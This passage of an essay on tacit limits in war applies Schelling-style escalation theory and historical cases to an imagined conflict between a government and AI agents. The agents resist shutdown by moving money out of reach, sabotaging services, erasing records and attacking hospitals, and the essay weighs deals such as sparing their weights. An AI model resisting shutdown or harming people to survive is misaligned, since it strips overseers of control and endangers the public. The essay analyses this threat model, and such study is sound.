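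Kahn's escalation ladder allows for accidental nuclear use. His rung 15, "barely nuclear war", covers a nuclear weapon fired by mistake or without authority, or one that a government fires on purpose while pretending otherwise. He placed it below the threshold of nuclear use because he assumed the enemy would accept it as an accident or an isolated episode. A threshold that allows for accidents survives more of them, but it also makes it easier for a government to pass off deliberate use as an accident.

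### Does escalation run by itself?

Kahn thought that nuclear annihilation was unlikely to come through accident, though nations might choose to escalate all the way to it. By contrast, Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, describe spiral theorists, including the political scientist Robert Jervis, who see escalation as a partly automatic process largely outside human control. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson said that his equations for arms races described "what people would do if they did not stop to think."

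According to an essay in Prospect, Kahn wrote in 1960 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but his views changed after the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis suggested that leaders could manage a confrontation step by step. He noticed a similar change in his lecture audiences when he asked what the president should do if a Soviet strike obliterated New York. Around 1960, most listeners wanted a massive response without further communication. By 1965, the overwhelming majority wanted the president to get on the hot line to Moscow. Their answers are evidence that people had learned to imagine stopping a nuclear war, but they are much weaker evidence of what people would do in one.

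Kilgour and Zagare test this with a game. A challenger can leave things alone or start a conflict, in which case the defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. If the defender responds in kind, the challenger can stop there, which leaves a limited conflict, or escalate. The defender can then give in or escalate too, and if both escalate the result is all-out conflict. Kilgour and Zagare assume that both sides would rather keep the peace than fight a limited conflict, and that each would like to escalate if the other would not escalate in return.

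If the two sides know each other's preferences, limited conflict never happens in this game. In Kilgour and Zagare's illustrative figures, the challenger gets 100 if the defender concedes, 60 from leaving things alone and 40 from a limited conflict. The challenger stays at peace if it knows that the defender will resist and hold firm, or if the defender knows that the challenger would back down rather than fight an all-out conflict. Otherwise the challenger starts a conflict and the defender concedes at once.

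This changes if the challenger is uncertain and thinks the defender is equally likely to concede or to respond in kind. Starting a conflict is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 on average, more than the 60 from not starting one, so the challenger goes ahead. (On these figures it would do so for any chance of resistance below two thirds.) Half the time the defender resists, and the challenger must decide whether to escalate. Escalating brings 45 if the defender gives in, but at best 25 if the defender matches it, compared with 40 for stopping. The challenger should therefore stop if it sees at least a one in four chance that the defender will match it. Since a defender that was willing to resist at the lower level is likely to be willing at the higher one too, the challenger usually does stop. For the conflict to stay small, the defender must also hold back from escalating first, which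 it will do if it thinks the challenger would probably hit back.

Kilgour and Zagare conclude that when both sides can seriously hurt each other, a limited conflict will probably begin with a miscalculation and stay limited because the other side's response corrects it. They see this pattern in several Cold War crises. Their game-theoretic model also implies that a defender with no credible way to respond in kind, like the United States under Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation, can only concede or escalate, so it can't have a limited conflict. A government whose only tool against AI agents was a general shutdown of data centres would be in the same position.

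The theory can't predict when a limited conflict will occur, because for any set of beliefs that permits one, the game has at least one other equilibrium in which none occurs. It also leaves out conflicts that one side prefers to the status quo, as Prussia did when it attacked Austria in 1866. The imagined conflict may well be of this sort, since the government might rather fight than leave the agents running. In that case the conflict could start without a miscalculation, but the reason to stop would still be that each side expects the other to match the next step.

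The game doesn't refute the spiral theorists either, because it shows that players who stop to think can halt an escalation, whereas Richardson was describing people who don't. It also assumes that both sides always know whether someone has crossed the line between the lower and higher levels, and that they agree crossing it is serious. How far a real conflict can be controlled depends a good deal on whether it has such a line.

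### A ladder for the imagined conflict

Here is a rough ladder for the government and the AI agents.

| Step | What the government might do | What the agents might do | Possible threshold above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and financial pressure | Obtain court orders, freeze accounts | Hire lawyers, move money out of reach | First interference with the other side's computing |
| Cutting off computing | Close a site, revoke access | Interrupt the developer's commercial services | First lasting damage |
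| Damage to property | Destroy machines | Ruin equipment, erase records | First serious harm to outsiders |
| Attacks on essential services | Cut power to data centres that hospitals also use | Disrupt hospitals, payments or electricity | First death |
| Loss of life | Use lethal force against people helping the agents | Attack in order to kill | None |

The first death is probably the most conspicuous line, and "no deaths" has the simplicity that Schelling looked for. But it may not be clear whether either side has crossed that line. If a hospital loses its records for a day and a patient dies a week later, it may be impossible to tell whether the outage caused the death.

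The lower rungs are harder to tell apart. The government can freeze any share of the money, so neither side has an obvious place to stop between a tenth and nine tenths. Erasing records damages something valuable but leaves no visible physical damage, and a program that overheats a server only interrupts computing until the server burns out, which is physical destruction. Shared data centres cause the worst confusion, because the government may think it is only cutting off the agents' computing when it is also shutting down a hospital. It would then be harming outsiders two rungs earlier than it intended.

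A line between cyberattacks and physical attacks could simplify the middle of the ladder. A cyberattack on a power grid can do more damage than a bomb on a warehouse, so the line would not consistently separate lesser harms from greater ones. It could still become a threshold if both sides came to see the two kinds of attack as fundamentally different, as Schelling thought people saw nuclear weapons and high explosives.

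Even if the line held, it would not restrain the two sides equally. The agents would probably do most of their fighting through computers, and could cause a lot of harm without crossing it. The government's most reliable weapons are physical, such as cutting off the agents' power. A limit can work even if it favours one side, as Schelling's river example shows, but only if the disadvantaged side still prefers it to having no limit, and a government that was losing on the networks might not prefer it.

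## How well has unspoken restraint worked between human enemies?

Limits that favour one side have lasted in real wars. In Korea, American aircraft stayed out of Manchuria, although Chinese fighters flew from airfields there and returned to them for safety. When American bombers attacked the bridges over the Yalu in November 1950, their orders confined them to the Korean end. In the passages from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling says the Communist side left alone the bases in Japan, the vital port of Pusan, and American ships at sea, except for fire from shore batteries. Nobody negotiated these limits. Each favoured one side, but together they gave both sides something to lose.

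The United States also fought in Korea without nuclear weapons, and Schelling thought this limit mattered most in the long run. A government that wanted to be free to use them later, in Berlin or Vietnam, would have had good reason to use them in Korea even without a military need, so that people would see them as ordinary weapons. Because the United States held back, each further year without nuclear use made using them a bigger step.

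Korea also shows how badly a warning can fail. In early October 1950, as American troops prepared to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if they did. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing, partly because they distrusted the ambassador. China then sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and the front eventually settled close to the parallel. The Yalu River had worked as a limit without any announcement, but China's line at the parallel depended on Washington believing the warning.

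### The secret air war

Another Korean limit failed without the public noticing. Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea for two years, so Osgood was wrong to say that the superpowers had never fought each other directly in the limited wars after 1945. Interviews with former Soviet pilots and newly opened archives revealed this in the early 1990s, as Arbitter (2020) recounts in *Book Review*. Declassified American documents then showed that American officials had known about the Soviet pilots and had worked to keep them secret.

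In *Secret wars*, Carson argues that both governments were trying to keep the war limited. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, secrecy helps by keeping hawks at home from demanding a bigger war and by signalling to the other side that the intervention will stay small. Other major powers almost always detect a covert intervention, so secrecy works only if the enemy keeps quiet too. Carson calls this collusion, by which he mostly means tacit cooperation, according to Lawfare. He finds similar behaviour in several other wars, including the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam and Afghanistan.

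Governments have other reasons to hide what they know about an enemy, such as protecting their intelligence sources, and these are hard to separate from a wish to limit the war. But the Korean case contradicts a belief that Schelling reported and doubted, that regular combat between Soviet and American troops would in itself amount to general war. The two sides fought each other repeatedly, and the war stayed in Korea. The case also complicates the idea that a threshold works because everyone can see it. The enemy has to notice a breach to respond to it, but a breach that voters and allies also notice can be harder to forgive.

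### Three limits in one war

The best test of why some limits hold comes from the Second World War, because in 1939 Britain and Germany both wanted three limits to hold and tried to keep them against each other. Between the wars, most governments had condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. The limit on submarine attacks collapsed within weeks and the limit on bombing within a year, but neither side used gas on the battlefield against the other. Legro (1995), in *Cooperation under Fire*, concluded that the armed forces' organisational cultures, meaning their beliefs and customs about how to fight, explained the difference better than the balance of power or international norms.

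Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, tests the argument on accidents. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered his captains to obey the rules because submarine attacks had helped to bring America into the previous war. The U-30's captain claimed that the ship was zigzagging without lights. Both claims were false, and the evening was clear. Britain believed the attack was deliberate and adopted countermeasures, some of which went against the spirit of the rules. German submarine officers cited these measures when they asked to attack merchant ships freely, and by October they were largely doing so.

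Legro traces the accidental sinking of the *Athenia* to training. German crews had learned to attack merchant shipping and never to miss an opportunity, and they received instructions on the rules only on the eve of war. The British navy thought of submarines as scouts and occasional hunters of warships. In its first submarine accident of the war, a week after the *Athenia*, one British submarine sank another. In December a British submarine sighted the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the law required for merchant ships, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the submarine could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

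The limit on bombing cities failed differently. On the night of 11 May 1940 British aircraft bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and on 15 May the British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Germany did not retaliate in kind. Hitler apparently assumed that someone had been rash, or that the British air force had acted on its own. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets about twenty miles east of London and dropped their bombs on the city, killing four people. The next day Churchill sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin, and the reprisals that followed ended any restraint on bombing cities.

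Legro doubts the familiar account, told in The Past's *The Battle of Britain*, that Churchill mistook the German raid on London for a deliberate attack on civilians. The raid was too small to look like a planned breach of such an important limit, and in July Churchill had already asked for the means to bomb Berlin by 1 September. British intelligence may even have read messages showing that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London. Legro's explanation is that the Royal Air Force had spent twenty years preparing to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, so it offered Churchill that option and argued for it. The German air force, by contrast, mainly supported the army. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* likewise finds that it never seriously prepared for a strategic air campaign against Britain.

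There were accidents with gas too. In 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly but without much evidence, that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari, and the gas spread through the harbour and the town. The Allies first hid the cause, then prepared a statement repeating that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first. When reports in 1942 left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, the British army preferred to ignore them.

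According to Legro, neither side's armed forces wanted a gas war. The German army relied on fast movement, which gas would have slowed. British officers disliked the interference from chemists that gas brought, and the air force would not give up bomber space that could carry explosives. Commanders treated accidents as accidents unless they wanted to use the weapon involved, in which case an accident gave them an excuse.

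Schelling's point that "none" is easier to hold than "a little" also fits part of this pattern, since a rule against bombing civilians is open to dispute when bombers miss by miles and factories stand among houses. Legro's theory explains why two navies under the same rule behaved so differently, which Schelling's point does not. But as Legro concedes, where military culture favours escalation, his theory predicts the same outcome as the older view that armed forces always push to escalate. The evidence that favours his theory over the older one therefore comes from cases of restraint, and several of these also have a strategic explanation. British silence about Japan's use of gas protected India, which was vulnerable to gas attack, and Hitler wanted peace with Britain so that he could turn east. Legro replies that the British still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no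 longer at risk, and that German restraint continued after July 1940, when Britain had plainly decided to fight on.

Germany's restraint towards Britain did not extend to the Soviet Union. Schelling observed that governments kept to the Geneva rules on prisoners to a remarkable extent because each wanted the other to do the same. Most British and American prisoners in German hands survived, but about three million Soviet prisoners died, more than half of those Germany captured. Germany's leaders regarded them as racially inferior and meant to destroy the Soviet state.

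### Quiet trenches

In parts of the Western Front between 1914 and 1918, ordinary soldiers fought less aggressively than their generals wanted. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed this "live and let live" system from diaries, letters and veterans' memories. It lasted longer than the Christmas truce of 1914. Artillery fired at the same place at the same hour so the enemy could keep clear. Each side left the other's ration parties alone at mealtimes because both had to eat. Snipers hit the same spot on a wall again and again, which showed their accuracy and warned the enemy without hurting anyone.

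Soldiers in the trenches enforced the arrangement by retaliating in kind, often more heavily. If one side shelled the road that brought up food, the other shelled the road opposite. It helped that the same units faced each other for weeks, and that a unit leaving the line could explain the arrangement to its replacement. The political scientist Robert Axelrod later used the trenches as a leading example in his theory of cooperation through repeated dealings.

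Generals eventually broke up much of the system by ordering raids on enemy trenches. A battery could shell an empty field and report that it had done its duty, but a raiding party had to return with prisoners or show casualties of its own. Once raids began, neither side could count on the other to leave it alone. Soldiers at the front could keep the peace only while their commanders could not check whether they were fighting.

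### Graduated pressure on North Vietnam

In the trenches, each side only needed the other to keep doing what it was already doing. In Vietnam, the United States used limited force to try to make its enemy give something up, which is harder.

In August 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval bases in reply to reported attacks on its ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. President Johnson called the response "limited and fitting", and all but one of the 33 senators on the two committees concerned approved. Schelling pointed out that North Vietnam's judgment mattered most, since the next step was up to North Vietnam. North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer on 2 August, but the United States was responding to a second attack, reported on 4 August, that historians now think almost certainly never happened. If so, the United States had carefully matched its reprisal to an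 attack that North Vietnam knew it had not made.

The United States bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968, escalating gradually. Washington kept its aircraft away from the centre of Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and the Chinese border for long periods, and paused the bombing several times, once for 37 days, to give North Vietnam a chance to negotiate. The planners were relying on the power to hurt, but North Vietnam kept sending soldiers south. Its leaders cared far more about uniting the country than the Americans did about preventing it, and Soviet and Chinese aid made up for much of the damage. They could also read each pause as a sign that Washington was tired of the war rather than as an offer to negotiate.

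During the Vietnam War, restraint worked between the United States and China. China sent hundreds of thousands of engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam, but no combat infantry to the South. The United States never invaded the North. After the Korean War, both governments took seriously the chance that crossing the wrong line would bring the other's army into the fighting in Vietnam. But the limits that kept the war from spreading did not make North Vietnam give way, and they may have made it easier for the North to hold out.

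### Red lines since 2022

Russia declared many red lines after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Ukraine's supporters crossed most of them gradually. They sent rocket launchers, then modern tanks, then F-16 fighters, and after each delivery Russia protested but did not attack the suppliers. In September 2024 President Putin said that letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles into Russia would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia. The United States allowed it two months later. Russia loosened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not go to war with NATO.

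Two simpler limits lasted much better. NATO governments sent no combat units to fight Russia's army, and Russia did not openly attack the depots and railways in Poland through which weapons reached Ukraine. Western governments did accuse Russia of covert sabotage on their territory, which fits Carson's point that states take some of their larger risks through actions they can deny.

It is hard to know how much the Russian threats achieved. They may have been bluffs from the start. But Western leaders spread their weapons deliveries to Ukraine over years and delayed some for fear of escalation, so nobody learned what Russia would have done if everything had arrived at once. Such caution was typical of earlier crises too. Kilgour and Zagare point out that Soviet and American leaders were extremely careful in the worst moments of the Cold War and rarely tried to win by looking reckless.

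The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted four days. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. It said it had hit only militant bases, had avoided military ones, and did not want to escalate. Pakistan reported civilian deaths and said it had shot down Indian aircraft. The two sides then exchanged artillery fire, drones and missiles, and by 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire that day.

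In the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, neither army invaded and neither country used a nuclear weapon. India had also declared military targets off limits, but that limit lasted only days. The ceasefire was not tacit, since the two armies' directors of operations spoke by telephone. The United States claimed to have mediated, which India denied. Each crisis had gone further than the last, and a step that ends without disaster can become the starting point for the next crisis. India announced ground raids just across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016, bombed one site in Pakistan itself in 2019, and hit targets in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, in 2025.

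### Do limited wars prove restraint?

The number of limited wars is poor evidence of how strong restraint is. Osgood's fifty or more include many in which one side was too weak to do worse or the great powers had little interest. Even the Korean War is weaker evidence than it seems. China's fighters had a short range, and American bombing made it very hard to keep airfields working in North Korea, so the Communist side might not have managed to bomb Pusan heavily if it had tried. The United States had only a few hundred nuclear weapons and wanted them for a possible war in Europe. Schelling counts it as restraint that Pusan was not heavily bombed and that nuclear weapons were not used. Deliberate choice surely played a part, but no one can say exactly how much.

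Some wars are left out of counts of limited wars because their limits failed. People remember the Second World War as a total war, though it began with three limits, two of which broke down. If researchers study only wars that stayed small, they will find limits in all of them and miss the larger wars that also began with limits. Legro's comparison partly avoids this problem because it includes successes and failures from one war, with the same two enemies and the same stakes.

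The most informative cases are those in which the side that held back had both the means and a strong motive to go further. The best example is probably Germany's failure to use nerve gas in 1944 and 1945. Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not possess, and was losing a war that its leaders regarded as a fight for survival. But in 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros had told Hitler that the Allies could probably make tabun too, so even this restraint may have depended partly on a mistake about what the enemy could do.

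Smoke (1977), in *War*, studied a wider range of conflicts: the Seven Years' War, the Crimean War, Prussia's wars against Austria and France, and the Spanish Civil War. He defined escalation as crossing a conspicuous limit of the war when nobody can know the full consequences, including how the enemy's reaction might lead to further crossings. He found that whether a war stays limited depends on its particular circumstances, such as the belligerents' tacit agreements, their immediate and latent aims, and their relative strength, and that analysts have to work these out for each conflict. The critic for Kirkus Reviews thought the case studies the most interesting part of the book and the general conclusions thin, and called this one trivial. Smoke may still be right, because these wars show how much can depend on something outside the fighting. In 1866 Austria could not hurt Prussia enough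 to deter it. According to Kilgour and Zagare, who draw on Smoke, the war stayed small because Prussia believed that France might step in to protect Austria. After Prussia won the decisive battle, Bismarck overruled his generals and offered Austria generous terms.

### Conditions for restraint

The cases in which enemies held back have four things in common, though not always to the same degree.

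- Recognisable limits. Both sides could identify the limit without discussing it. The Yalu and "no gas" lasted, while a succession of Russian red lines about types of weapon did not.
- Visible breaches. Each side could tell when the other had crossed the limit, and could usually tell who had done it. The Soviet pilots show that the enemy's knowledge is enough, and that the public need not know.
- Continued dealings. Each side expected to face the other again soon, so that it could reward restraint and punish a breach. Soldiers in the trenches had this, and German leaders did not expect it with the Soviet state.
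- Something left to lose. Each side still had things the other could destroy but had not. China had its Manchurian airfields and the United States had Pusan and Japan.

The four conditions do not guarantee restraint. In August 1940 Britain and Germany both recognised a limit on bombing capitals, could see at once when bombs fell on one, and expected the war to continue. London and Berlin were also still almost entirely intact. The limit collapsed because Churchill and his air force saw more to gain from bombing Germany than from sparing it, so the situation was no longer the stag hunt described earlier.

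## Would humans and AI systems recognise the same limits?

The Yalu and "no gas" lasted as limits partly because both sides could identify them without discussion. Human enemies have a lot in common before they start fighting, including maps, calendars and some idea of what a civilian is. An AI system might know about all of these and still find other things more conspicuous. Both sides could then be willing to hold back and still fail to contain the conflict, because each would stop at a line the other had not noticed.

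### How strangers find the same answer

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates the problem with a man who loses his wife in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. Working out where she would like to go doesn't help him, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. They will meet only if some place is so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

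Schelling tried puzzles like this on an informal sample of people, who won if their answers matched. When they had to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they could write down any positive number, two fifths chose 1. He also asked where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if neither had instructions. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

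The rules of the game give no reason to prefer noon to eleven o'clock, since any time works if both people choose it. The players succeeded by using what they knew about each other. Schelling thought his sample might have chosen Grand Central because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to New York run to that station. He also said that ordinary people lost in a circular field may go to its centre, but only people trained in mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

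Focal points also depend on how much detail the players see. In another puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill without talking. Of the 16 people who answered, 12 proposed that the poorer pay $10 and the richer $15. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, most people in both positions split the bill in half, because the extra facts had made the income figures less prominent. Similarly, different features might stand out to a minister who sees a map with a few large data centres and to an AI system that tracks thousands of details about the network connecting them, even if both reasoned in the same way.

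### Goldstein's missing landmarks

Goldstein thinks most of the landmarks human enemies rely on would be missing from a war with AI systems. Human armies can protect their own civilians by leaving the enemy's alone. But if any AI system can join the fighting, none of them is clearly a civilian, so humans can't offer to spare AI civilians in return for the safety of their own. There may be no AI prisoners either, so rules on the treatment of prisoners might protect only humans.

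Territory is also a problem, because armies sometimes spare farms and homes partly so that the enemy will spare theirs, and AI systems may not have any land. Their data centres may be in human cities, so there may be no obvious way to attack them without killing many people. Distance also normally weakens an attacker, which makes it easier for powers on different continents to leave each other alone, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent in a conflict with AI systems.

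Goldstein argues that the usual categories of weapons may mean little to an AI system, which might not regard nuclear weapons as a greater threat than any others. The two sides would also have no Geneva Convention. He concludes that without such shared categories and rules, a conflict could move inescapably towards total war.

Some of these gaps matter more than others. As the Yalu example showed, a threshold can hold even if it marks no militarily important difference. An AI system can use the nuclear threshold without fearing nuclear weapons more than other weapons, as long as it knows that people treat nuclear weapons as a separate category and will respond accordingly.

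The mixing of data centres and cities could help limit a conflict, because a government is unlikely to bomb its own capital to destroy servers. The heaviest attacks on the AI side would therefore be off limits from the start. But this would not restrain the AI side, and as the imagined conflict showed, a government can harm its own citizens without bombing anything if hospitals use the same data centres as the AI systems.

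The civilian problem is harder because it is about motive. Even if AI agents understand that people care about the difference between soldiers and civilians, they still need a reason to respect it. The usual reason is to keep one's own civilians safe, but AI agents may not have any.

### Does a limit need a counterpart?

In a passage from *Arms and Influence* that Goldstein quotes, Schelling asks whether a side can answer "in kind" when its enemy crosses a threshold, or whether the same step is "unavailable to the other or meaningless for it". In the Second World War, for example, Britain could have answered gas with gas. Goldstein argues that tit for tat, the policy of treating others as they have treated you, only makes sense if a side can do something that resembles what the other side did to it.

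A reprisal does not have to match the breach it answers in order to deter. According to the excerpts on Isegoria, Schelling describes the essence of a reprisal as an action that one side had been withholding and could have gone on withholding. In Korea, the two sides withheld quite different actions: the United States did not bomb Manchuria, and the other side did not attack Pusan. China had no nuclear weapons, so it could not have answered an American nuclear attack in kind, but the limit on nuclear use still held.

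Symmetry matters more for deciding how large a reprisal should be. Suppose the agents interrupt the developer's services, and the government freezes an amount of money it considers equally painful. If the agents rate this harm at one and a half times their own original act, they will think they are being generous if they merely match it. The government may then make the same mistake. If every reply does one and a half times the harm of the act before it, the fifth reply does about 7.6 times the harm of the original act, although each side believes it is being fair. Human enemies misjudge each other this way too, but soldiers in the trenches who shelled a road because the enemy had shelled theirs could at least compare one road with another.

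Differences between the sides make restraint more fragile, as Goldstein argues, but not impossible. AI agents and a government could deter each other with different kinds of threats if each knew roughly what the other valued. They would also need some common way to measure retaliation to keep it from escalating.

### What could stand in for cities and prisoners?

An AI side may have more to lose than Goldstein's list suggests. Here are some possible counterparts:

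- Computing sites. These are the nearest thing to territory, because they are physical, hard to move, and easy to count. A government could leave certain sites alone as long as the agents left hospitals alone. But a site that the agents share with a hospital is not clearly theirs.
- Stored model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model again. A government that shuts down the agents but keeps their weights is doing something similar to taking prisoners. "Delete nothing" is also as simple as "no gas". The limit is worth little, however, if there are many copies.
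- Continued operation. Each side can interrupt the other for a time, and an hour is the same length for both. That would provide a common measure, though not an equal one. Software that resumes exactly where it stopped may lose only the hour, while a hospital that loses its records for an hour may lose a patient.
- Human lives. These have no direct AI counterpart. "No deaths" protects only people, so the agents would need something different in return, unless they already wanted to keep people alive for other reasons, such as needing them to maintain power stations.

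In one possible bargain, the AI agents would cause no deaths and the government would not delete the agents. Both limits are absolute, and both rule out a loss that is hard or impossible to reverse. But they are comparable only if the agents act to preserve their weights. If the agents cared only about finishing some task this week, a promise to keep them in storage would be worth nothing to them, and the government would have to offer running time instead.

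AI systems uninvolved in the conflict could be something like civilians. A hospital's scheduling program is not a party to the dispute, even if it runs on the same kind of model as the agents that are. It is unclear whether those agents would care what happened to it. Software can also change roles more easily than people can, since the same model might schedule appointments in the morning and attack a network in the afternoon. A government that suspected this might treat every copy of the model as an enemy.

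### What language models find obvious

Goldstein's argument is most persuasive for AI systems that know little of human culture. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including histories of war, treaties, and a great deal about rivers and borders, so they may share many human ideas of what stands out. But a model could know what people find obvious and still not settle on it when the two sides cannot talk.

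Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 models with people, using questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, each with a short list of options, such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The instructions took three forms. Under "pick", people simply chose an option. Under "guess", they guessed what a randomly assigned partner would choose. Under "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same option.

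Aharon and colleagues asked each model each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. Their main analysis covers seven openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, which Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025.

They measured agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If mⱼ of n players chose option j, the index is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). In Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle, 42 players split 36 to 6, so the index is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75. Multiplying the index by the number of options normalises it, giving 1.5 here. Random choices score about 1 on the normalised index, and perfect agreement scores the number of options, such as 2 for a coin.

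Aharon and colleagues pooled the results of the seven models and found that, under "pick", the models beat humans on both the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. Under "guess" and "coordinate", the models were still competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but humans did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

| Questions and instruction | Humans | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
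| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' success under "pick" is weak evidence that they can coordinate, because no participant was trying to match another. People chose what they liked and scored barely above chance, while the models gave similar answers because they had similar tendencies. In Nottingham, the human score rose from 1.20 under "pick" to 2.18 under "coordinate", but the Qwen score rose only from 1.99 to 2.14. People seem to have changed their answers when they needed to agree, while the Qwen models seem mostly to have given the answers they would have given anyway.

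Models also matched members of their own family better than models from other families. The table pairs each family only with itself, and the human advantage in Nottingham largely disappears. Aharon and colleagues nevertheless write that people kept their lead in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate", even when the models came from a single family. Agents that all run on one model might therefore settle on a common limit among themselves without much discussion. That would make it easier for a government to reach a settlement with the whole group, but it would also help the agents act together against the government.

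### Why the models missed the human answer

People and models differed most on three of the Nottingham questions. Given a list of days and times, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two options. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, which is famous for its beaches and theme parks. The models tended to choose whichever option came first. Given champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate when trying to coordinate.

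Another Nottingham question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people guessing a partner's answer chose 2000. Many models chose 1979, because it is the only prime number on the list. Like Schelling's centre of gravity, 1979 is a good focal point if all the players notice that it is prime, but very few people would think of that.

Aharon and colleagues tested two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning did not improve coordination. The high setting sometimes made it worse. The larger model often argued at length and then settled on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option, even though the options were in random order. Giving an AI system more time to think during a conflict would therefore not necessarily bring it closer to the limit that people had in mind.

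The researchers also tested three added instructions. One asked the models to choose an option unlike the others, and another listed general features that make an option stand out, such as being unique or central. On average, neither changed the scores much. The third told the models to answer as people from the relevant city, with partners from the same city. With this prompt, the models matched or beat the human scores in both cities. On the list of days and times, they chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 out of 5. So the models had learned which answers people would favour, but they did not use that knowledge until the prompt identified their partners.

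Even with the high reasoning setting and the culture prompt, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. The prompt directed the model to the right city, but not to the fact most people there would think of first. On the list of American states, the culture prompt did not help at all. The instruction to choose the odd one out raised the models' score to 2.86, almost the same as the human 2.88, but the models chose Ontario, the only option in Canada, while the people had chosen Florida. Both groups matched well among themselves but would have failed to match each other.

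### Can models match people?

A model's score when playing with other models does not show how well it would do with a human partner, which matters more for human-AI conflict. Aharon and colleagues come closest to testing this in an appendix that mixes human answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. Under "coordinate", adding the model's answers lowered the normalised index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

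The second figure understates how poorly people and the model matched each other, because it averages over all pairs in the mixture. A fall of 0.87 from the human score of 2.18 leaves 1.31. If half the answers came from people and half from the model, a quarter of all pairs contained two people, a quarter contained two copies of the model, and half contained one of each. Pairs of people scored 2.18, and pairs of copies could hardly have scored less than 1, the level of chance. For the average to be 1.31, the mixed pairs must have scored about 1 at most, so a person and the model would have matched no more often than chance on the Nottingham questions.

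But the test put the model at a disadvantage. The standard instructions said that its partner was another language model, so it had no reason to look for the human answer. The culture prompt said that the partner was human, and this reduced the loss from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam and from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham. AI agents in a real conflict would know that their enemies were human and would have far better reasons to study them than a model has in a test.

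Landmarks on a real map may be harder for models to agree on. Aharon and colleagues showed two models maps from 65 searches for missing hikers and asked whether each hiker was found near a conspicuous feature, such as a trail junction or a lake. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered yes in 36 cases and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 19. If two AI systems looking at the same map disagree this much about which places stand out, a government can't assume that an AI system will recognise a river or road as the natural place to stop.

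War is in some ways an easier setting than these experiments. The Nottingham lists contain no option as conspicuous as the first use of a nuclear weapon or the first death, and most people have never had to agree on a year. War is harder in other ways, because the two sides don't get a list of five possible limits. Each has to notice a possible limit before it can expect the other to keep to it. The people and models in these experiments also lost only points when they failed to match, whereas a first failure in a war may destroy the trust both sides would need to try again.

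### When the two sides want different limits

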